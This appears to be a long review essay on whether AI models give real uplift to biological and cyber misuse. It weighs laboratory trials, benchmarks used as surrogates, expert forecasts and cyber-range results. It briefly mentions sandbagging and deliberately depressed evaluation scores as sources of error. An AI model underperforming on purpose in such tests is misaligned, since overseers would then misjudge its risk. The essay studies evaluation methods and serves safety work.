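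In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors at SecureBio (2026) take the opposing side. They argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years of experience, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so laboratory inexperience offers little protection against it. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year.

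Those students mostly had teachers and classmates, which a lone attacker might not. The Active Site trial is better evidence of what people can learn alone because its participants had no instruction, and its results were mixed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that people need a mentor to learn such skills. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at virus production, and the recount for cloning shows that lack of manual skill was only part of the reason.

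Arguing about how strong the barrier is can also distract from the question of uplift, which is how much a model lowers that barrier. If most novices can learn a technique from videos within a few weeks, inexperience is poor protection, as Jia and colleagues warn, but a model also has less to add, because many people would have succeeded without it. A government planning its defences against biological attacks should worry about a low barrier whether or not models lower it further, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the uplift.

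Automation may eventually make the dispute less important. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using programs written by an OpenAI model. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill, but they would still have to get access to one.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Other hands-on studies have been rare, and either very small or short. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues still relied on the Active Site trial for randomised evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks.

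*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the small trials, which the researchers ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory where they work. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

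Three of the five people in the model group succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in the model group's favour would occur about 26% of the time even if the model made no difference. After a second attempt, four in the model group had succeeded. The paper reports three for the internet group, but its counts add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not reliably show what people could do alone.

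The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some people said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies will usually be too small for statistical tests, so they should concentrate on recording how a model helps or hinders people.

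They also recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone can do without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, a model can't raise the success rate much. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished it. A trial of this size is most likely to detect an effect on moderately difficult tasks, such as cell culture, but finishing one of them is weaker evidence that a person could complete a whole project.

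### High scores and a small effect

The Active Site trial is probably the closest anyone has come to checking biology benchmarks against physical work. It used models that outscored experts on the benchmarks, set tasks in the same area of biology, and measured the outcome in the same summer. If high benchmark scores readily translated into practical help, the trial should have found a large effect, but it did not.

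The gap is more telling for the cloning task because one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used to select the models also covered cloning. Much of what went wrong in that task happened on paper before anyone began lab work, so the difficulty of physical work can't account for the whole gap. Hong and colleagues suggest another reason: experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

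However, the trial cannot show whether benchmark scores rank models correctly. Everyone in the model group could use the same selection of models, so there was no group with lower-scoring models for comparison. A benchmark might exaggerate how much every model helps and still identify the one that helps most. Testing this would require several trials with models of different ability, and METR has proposed running a trial about every six months to check benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench. But it took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

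The pooled ratio of 1.42 is much smaller than the ratios from written trials. The physical work cannot explain the whole difference, because the participants, tasks and scoring also differed. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift estimates across such different kinds of study.

The laboratory result is only a proxy for misuse, since the trial did not measure whether anyone would attempt an attack or could prepare one without being caught. The small effect on participants' success rate is some evidence that the 2025 models added little to the danger from novices working alone. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, and a developer could not use it to rule out dangerous help from a 2026 model that no longer makes the same mistakes.

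## Whether benchmark scores can stand in for laboratory trials

A trial like Active Site's takes weeks to run and longer to prepare. According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Developers who want to know how much a new model would help people in a laboratory therefore have to estimate it from a quicker measure, most obviously benchmark scores.

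### The case for benchmarks

The strongest defence of benchmarks is SecureBio's 2026 essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom because they are easy to produce and rarely persuade sceptics. Benchmarks and other computer-based tests come next, followed by uplift trials in real laboratories. Actual attacks and near misses are at the top, although even these may not show whether the attacker needed AI.

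The essay compares benchmarks to test-tube studies of new drugs, which are better evidence than reasoning about how a drug ought to work and much cheaper than a trial in patients. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. A developer can run the same benchmark on every new model before release. If a properly elicited model scores badly, it probably doesn't pose the corresponding risk. Trials can also mislead people into concluding that there is no risk, when the task was too hard or the trial too short to detect one.

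SecureBio's most ambitious proposal is to use a few good trials to find "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark results that track how much models help people in the laboratory. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, at perhaps a tenth of the cost of another trial.

SecureBio has an interest in the answer because it builds such benchmarks. It helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that 57 virologists worked on, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The essay still ranks trials above benchmarks and calls the link between scores and potential harm "poorly understood".

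### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers also have to choose between measuring something early and waiting for the outcome that matters. A surrogate measure is a cheap, early measurement used in place of that outcome. For a vaccine, researchers might measure antibodies in the blood a few weeks after injection instead of waiting to see who falls ill.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard under which a measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing for an effect on it is a valid way to test for an effect on the true outcome. Later papers, including *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, break this standard into four conditions. For antibody levels to count as a surrogate, the vaccine must protect people from the disease, and it must change their antibody levels. People with higher levels must be less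 likely to fall ill. The antibodies must also account for the whole benefit, so that once we know someone's antibody level, knowing whether they were vaccinated doesn't improve our estimate of their risk.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous example of a surrogate failing it. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors treated the extra beats as a surrogate for the risk of death and gave patients drugs to suppress them. The trial randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two drugs had died (8.3%), more than double the rate among those taking a placebo (26 of 743, or 3.5%).

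The extra beats were a real warning sign, but the drugs also affected survival in some other way. A benchmark could fail similarly. Suppose scores and uplift have risen together across ordinary models, and a developer then trains its next model to forget the facts the benchmark covers. The score falls, but the model may be as good as ever at working out why a novice's experiment failed. The old relationship would predict a drop in uplift that doesn't happen.

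*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts uplift for novices may be a poor guide to uplift for trained biologists.

Vaccine research, from which SecureBio borrowed its phrase, is more encouraging. *Evidence for antibody as a protective correlate for COVID-19 vaccines* (Earle, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2021) compared antibody levels and efficacy across seven vaccines. The raw levels correlated poorly with efficacy, probably because laboratories measured them differently. Dividing each vaccine's level by the level in people who had recovered from COVID-19 raised the rank correlation to 0.79 for one type of antibody test and 0.93 for another. The researchers also predicted each vaccine's efficacy from data on the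 other six. The observed efficacy fell within the 95% interval for five of the seven vaccines with the first test and six with the second.

Another group had fitted a similar curve to seven vaccine trials. In *Predicting vaccine effectiveness against severe COVID-19 over time and against variants*, the group compared that curve with 157 estimates of protection from later studies and concluded that antibody levels do predict protection. No biology benchmark has been through either kind of check.

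### How to validate a benchmark

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether a proxy outcome resembles the real one. To show that a benchmark works as a surrogate, researchers have to measure both outcomes, not just write better questions.

Prentice's conditions are hard to apply to benchmark scores. Each person in a vaccine trial has their own antibody level, so a single trial provides thousands of comparisons. An AI model's benchmark score is the same for everyone who uses it, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the model by studying one model's users. They have to compare models, as Earle and colleagues compared vaccines.

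Researchers would run the same benchmark on several models of widely varying ability. They would then recruit one pool of participants and randomly assign each person either to a single model or to the internet alone, with the same tasks, time and equipment for everyone. Subtracting the internet group's success rate from each model group's rate would give each model's uplift. Finally, they would set one model aside, fit a line relating benchmark scores to uplift for the others, and check how well it predicts the uplift of the model they left out.

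The table gives invented results for five models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift in the trial (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 |
| B | 30% | 5 |
| C | 40% | 11 |
| D | 50% | 12 |
| E (left out) | 60% | 18 |

The best straight line through models A to D is

uplift = 0.3 × score − 2.5

The benchmark predicts an uplift of 15.5 points for model E, and the trial measured 18. Assuming that E would match model D would have given 12, so the benchmark's prediction was closer.

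Leaving out the newest model is a harder test than leaving out one from the middle, but it is closer to what developers need, because a new model usually scores higher than any model in the trial. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once models pass some threshold, as happened with coding agents. A line fitted to weaker models would not predict such a jump.

Such neat figures would be hard to get from real trials. If about 65% of people succeed with each model, a trial with 77 people per model can estimate the difference between two models only to within about 15 percentage points, and the whole gap between A and E is 14 points. To narrow that margin to 5 points, researchers would need about 700 people per model. They would also need many models, because with only seven, even a correlation of 0.8 between scores and uplift would have a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.97.

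Experiments with many models are feasible, at least for office work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none, and had experts grade their work out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Users improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

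Benchmark scores for the models working alone would have barely predicted the quality of this assisted work, although the trial had only a few dozen people per model and could have missed a modest trend. Newer models did save people more time. An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found in an experiment with 300 translators that models trained with more computing power improved both speed and grades. A score can therefore track uplift on one kind of work but not another, so a biology benchmark needs validating on laboratory work.

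### Why a pooled trial gives at most one data point

The Active Site trial can't provide a line like the one in the example, because everyone in its model group had access to the same set of models. That set also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues could therefore estimate the uplift only for the set as a whole, which gives one point. Testing the relationship would take at least three trials, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

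Even the one data point is imprecise, because a collection of models has no single benchmark score. Using the best model's score would assume everyone relied on that model, and using the average would assume they relied on all of them equally. Researchers could group participants by the model they used most, but participants chose which models to use, and the more able ones may have preferred a particular model.

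SecureBio suggests studying participants' conversations with the model to learn more from each trial. If the model failed to help participants avoid a common mistake, researchers could write benchmark questions about that mistake and see whether newer models answer them correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they compared 2025 and 2026 models. SecureBio's approach is a good way to choose benchmark questions, but it doesn't show how many more people would succeed with a newer model.

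### Rule-out after models overtook the experts

Developers didn't need this kind of calibration while they could use low benchmark scores to rule out dangerous capabilities, since a model that knew less about virology than a virologist was unlikely to give a novice expert help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's reported biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public benchmarks, models scored below experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025.

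Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring and a high one highly ambiguous. Suppose that 20 of 100 models could give a novice dangerous help, and that all 20 beat the experts on a benchmark. If 40 of the 80 harmless models also beat the experts, low scores rule out danger for the other 40, and a model that beats the experts has a 33% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% before the test. Once models have improved and 76 of the harmless 80 beat the experts, low scores rule out danger for only four. A model that beats the experts then has a 21% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before the test.

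Experts answer only about 22% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, so a model can beat them without being very reliable. Ho and Berg nevertheless consider this test more informative than the other common ones because it targets practical know-how. In part of the LAB-Bench benchmark, by contrast, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published procedures, although an attacker could read the correct version.

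This ambiguity led Anthropic to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a decision that Ho and Berg thought largely justified.

Harder questions are only a partial solution. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some difficult ones still do, and recent models have improved mainly on these. Such tasks are useful for ranking models but less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails a very hard problem may still be able to provide all the information a novice needs for an easier route.

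### Scores that are too low or too high

Errors in the scores would carry over into any prediction of uplift. In the earlier example, suppose model E could score 60% but gets only 45% because the testers don't give it a search tool. The line then predicts 11 points of uplift instead of 15.5. Sandbagging would also make the prediction too low. SecureBio raises the possibility that a developer could cause the same error by deliberately holding down a score to avoid costly safeguards.

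Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. If model E had memorised enough of the questions during training to score 75%, the line would predict 20 points. Benchmark designers try to prevent this by keeping some questions private and adding unique marker text to published ones to help people spot them in training data.

These errors are likely to vary from one generation of models to the next. Newer models are better at recognising tests, and the longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely its answers are to be in the training data. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out. An error of the same size for every model would matter little, because fitting the line would correct for it.

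SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly flagging a harmless one. A developer that relies on predicted uplift should therefore give more weight to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

### From predicted uplift to risk

A benchmark that passed all these checks would still predict only the result of a trial, which is itself a proxy for harm. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers, and its main theme is this gap between evaluation results and harm. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in or near biodefence, treats what evaluations measure and how much risk exists as separate questions that researchers have yet to fully connect.

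*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise lists the difficulty of inferring real-world risk from benchmark performance as a significant limitation of current evaluations. Murray and colleagues have tried to address this with a risk-modelling method that converts benchmark results into estimates of quantities such as an attacker's chance of success. The conversion still needs data or expert judgment, and trials of several models would be one of the few sources of data.

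### METR's proposal for regular trials

METR proposes laboratory trials every six months, which would check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. The trials would suit only releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

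Benchmarks and laboratory trials are closer in cost than SecureBio's comparison suggests. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, but LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, more than the Active Site trial's $1.9 million. Benchmarks save money mainly because developers can reuse them. METR points out that models overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens the time a benchmark can be used to rule out dangerous capabilities. But a benchmark could still serve as a correlate of uplift for as long as it distinguished between models, which SecureBio says is typically a few generations.

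METR also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true if all participants use the same selection of models, but validating a benchmark requires a separate group for each model. A trial with seven model groups and an internet group, each with 77 people, would require 616 participants, four times as many as Active Site had. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, it would cost $7.6 million, or less if many costs are fixed. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. It suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers recruit new participants as new models come out.

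### A comparison with software development

Uplift is easier to measure in software development, where researchers can time real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

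The models had impressive scores on coding benchmarks, and earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found large gains, including one of 56%. A prediction based on those results would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect. However, the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so AI had less to add. A novice in a laboratory is in nearly the opposite position, so the trial is a reason for caution about benchmarks in general, but it isn't evidence about biology.

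A follow-up by METR (2026) started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before finished 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR believes the true gains were larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for these reasons, but says the new data still suggest that recent models speed developers up.

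The effect of AI on these developers may therefore have reversed in about a year, which is a reason to repeat laboratory trials often. However, laboratory trials could have the same problem with their control groups. Fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but people who rely on AI could still refuse to join the internet group or drop out of it. If those people gain most from AI, the trials will understate uplift, and so will any benchmark that researchers calibrate against them.

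## What experts and forecasters infer from test results about harm

A trial can measure how many novices finish a set of laboratory tasks, but someone still has to judge how much that changes the chance of an epidemic. People usually make this judgment without stating a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which applies forecasting methods to policy questions, has asked for numbers in two surveys, one in 2025 that included a question about a benchmark result and a later one about the Active Site trial.

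### Predictions of the Active Site trial

For the later survey, Parry and colleagues recruited 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing any results, the participants predicted what share of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median, or middle, forecasts.

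| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecasters most clearly erred by overestimating how often people with models would succeed. They forecast 27%, but four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. Their forecast of 12% for people with only the internet was reasonable, because five of those 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%.

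The virologists made a different mistake, which was mainly to overestimate what beginners could do without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it.

None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest was between the virologists' forecast of 40% for the model group and everyone else's forecast of 20% (p = 0.065). When superforecasters were compared with the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.24 for the model group and 0.73 for the group without models. Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples. They consider the order robust, but all the forecasts were about a single trial, and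 a group that habitually gives low numbers will look skilled whenever the outcome is low.

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament that asked 169 people about threats to humanity. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

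### From the trial result to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. They counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks as human-caused. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the results, so some of that change may have been unrelated to the trial.

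The success rate with models was about a fifth of what forecasters had predicted, yet they lowered their risk estimate by only a third. This is defensible because the trial tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028, and because a novice's success rate is weak evidence about accidents or attacks by trained scientists.

Forecasters also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These figures lie close to a straight line:

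risk (%) = 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate with models (%)

The line gives 0.3% when 5% of people succeed, 0.7% when 25% do, and 1.2% when 50% do. It is as if forecasters attributed 0.2 percentage points of each figure to causes unrelated to novices using AI, and increased the rest in proportion to the novices' success rate. However, the line summarises group medians, so it may not describe how any individual forecaster reasoned.

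Forecasters treated uplift in the trial as a relevant but fairly weak signal of harm. They saw a much closer link between the trial tasks and the ability to make an influenza virus. After learning the results, they cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus considerably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. In their view, much of the uncertainty comes after the laboratory work, when an attacker would still have to want to use the virus, avoid arrest and start an epidemic.

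### The 2025 survey about benchmarks

The earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities that tests might reveal in early 2026.

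One of these was a model matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

Most survey participants did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to test existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

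In the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a written test but overestimated how much such models would help novices in a laboratory.

### Benchmark results against trial results

The next table compares how much different findings would change the forecasts. It includes the six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model of epidemics started by lone attackers and gave their own estimates.

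| Supposed finding | Survey | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model matches the best virologists on a benchmark | 2025 experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 2025 experts | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| In a trial, 25% succeed with models and 5% without | Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| AI enables 10% more science graduates to make influenza, and helps plan attacks | Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |

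Righetti's reviewers considered only lone attackers and counted epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

The 2025 experts gave slightly more weight to a benchmark score than to half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. This order seems wrong, because making the virus is much closer to causing harm than answering questions about it. The two medians are close enough that chance could explain the order, but it is still odd that the experts gave the two nearly equal weight.

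The fivefold rise may reflect an expectation of faster AI progress in general as well as any danger from the tested skill. Experts who expected models to match virologists after 2030 would take a match in early 2026 as a sign that AI was improving much faster than they had thought. The 2025 experts also answered before the trial showed that models could score high yet give little practical help.

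The later survey gives a rough check on the benchmark forecast. It began in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the virologists. If the new panel had reasoned as the 2025 experts did, its initial estimate should have been around 1.5%, but it was 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition of an outbreak.

This might be because the panels had different members, or because few of the new forecasters knew about o3's result. They may also have expected safeguards to limit the danger. The 2025 experts thought that protections against jailbreaks, closed model weights and mandatory screening of DNA orders would together lower the risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. Whatever the reason, the 1.5% is poor evidence of how much a benchmark result changes the risk.

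### What the forecasts cannot establish

Conditional forecasts record what people believe about a test's predictive validity. Even if 77 people think that uplift in a trial predicts outbreaks, whether it does remains an open question. Parry and colleagues found that outbreak forecasts converged considerably in the second survey, but people who have just seen each other's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

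Scoring the outbreak forecasts will probably never reveal much about their accuracy, because a year without a catastrophe provides little evidence about the risk. Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. They can't be scored unless the condition is met, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An outbreak in 2028 might also be an accident in which AI played no part.

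Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years at 50%. Under the usual scoring rules, a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so we can't tell from one such forecast whether the experts knew anything.

There is little evidence that people who predicted the trial well are also reliable about epidemics. The 15 forecasters who did best on the trial questions still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. Before they saw the trial results, their median forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a roughly 70-fold difference. Their median fell to 0.10% after they saw the results.

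The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Once 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, participants' accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term catastrophic risks. The more accurate participants therefore had no distinctive view for others to adopt, though forecasting skill may still be useful for judging such risks. The short-term questions were also an imperfect test of skill. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

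### Decisions still need an estimate

A developer that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to add safeguards, and that decision implies a view of how large the risk is. Righetti argues that, despite the uncertainty, a simple model at least makes this view explicit. In Righetti's survey, high and low estimates differed about tenfold for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths. Breaking the estimate into parts shows where the evidence is weakest. Righetti thinks it is weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether the virus would work.

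A very uncertain estimate can be enough to make a decision. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and a trial finds a fivefold uplift, which forecasters said would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The expected extra damage is $4 billion a year (0.004 × $1 trillion). Safeguards that prevented most of that damage for $100 million a year would be worth buying even if the forecasters had overstated the increase tenfold. If the safeguards cost $2 billion a year, the decision would depend heavily on whether the forecasters were right.

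Some evidence also supports using a panel's median forecast. In the 2022 tournament, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individual participants. A developer would therefore probably get more accurate forecasts from a panel than from a single virologist, at least on questions like those in the tournament.

Recorded forecasts also make it harder for people to say afterwards that they had expected a result. Without them, it would be hard to know how much the Active Site result should have changed anyone's mind. METR values the trial partly for this reason and partly because it measured what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

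Researchers can check forecasts of intermediate outcomes long before any epidemic. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25%, the panel would have been badly wrong about uplift, but it would already have stated how much such a result should raise its estimate of the risk. The 7% forecast could easily be too low, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that hampered the cloning task.

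AI models may make such forecasts much cheaper to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of models estimate catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Collecting forecasts more often won't make forecasts of catastrophes easier to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is not yet known whether they are as good at conditional ones.

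The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an expert survey that also covered easier-to-check outcomes, including smaller harmful events involving AI and financial losses from cybercrime.

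## Cyber misuse after release compared with cyber evaluations

Cyberattacks are common enough that a developer that expected little misuse of a new model could find out within a year whether it was right, which nobody can do for pandemics. Anthropic alone banned more than 800 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But developers have so far published their test results and misuse cases in forms that are hard to match up.

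### What cyber evaluations measure

The simplest cyber evaluations are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Some puzzles involve weak encryption, and others require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a website or program. More elaborate tests use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where the model must move from one machine to the next.

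Anthropic published puzzle results for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The number of challenges differs somewhat between the two sets of results.

| Type of challenge | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking websites | 12 of 15 | 13 of 13 |
| Breaking encryption | 8 of 22 | 16 of 18 |
| Exploiting flaws in software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
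| Working out what a compiled program does | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Attacking several networked machines | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

A model passes if it succeeds at least once in 30 attempts, so one with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of passing. This fairly measures what an attacker could do with a private copy of the target software, but in a live network any failed attempt might set off an alarm.

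Opus 4.6 also solved an average of 93% of the puzzles in Cybench, a public benchmark, with one attempt at each, up from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Cybench could no longer measure progress.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' cyber capabilities by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Sonnet 4.5 could complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at this success rate was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not determine how much longer a task the model could complete.

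AISI's ranges are harder. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. The model starts with access to the network. AISI notes that its ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

In December 2026, AISI announced results from a tougher cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to *OpenAI's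 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The result fits OpenAI's earlier decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, but both assessments measure capability rather than real-world misuse. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no defenders, and a set-up error gave Astra a head start. An attacker using the public version against a company with a security team would face a much harder task.

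### Attackers' behaviour and the damage they cause

In February 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even accurate capability scores would provide little information about risk. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and measures how reliably the model can do the task, which partly determines that frequency. Whether attackers adopt the model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires less skill or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts it and what they want.

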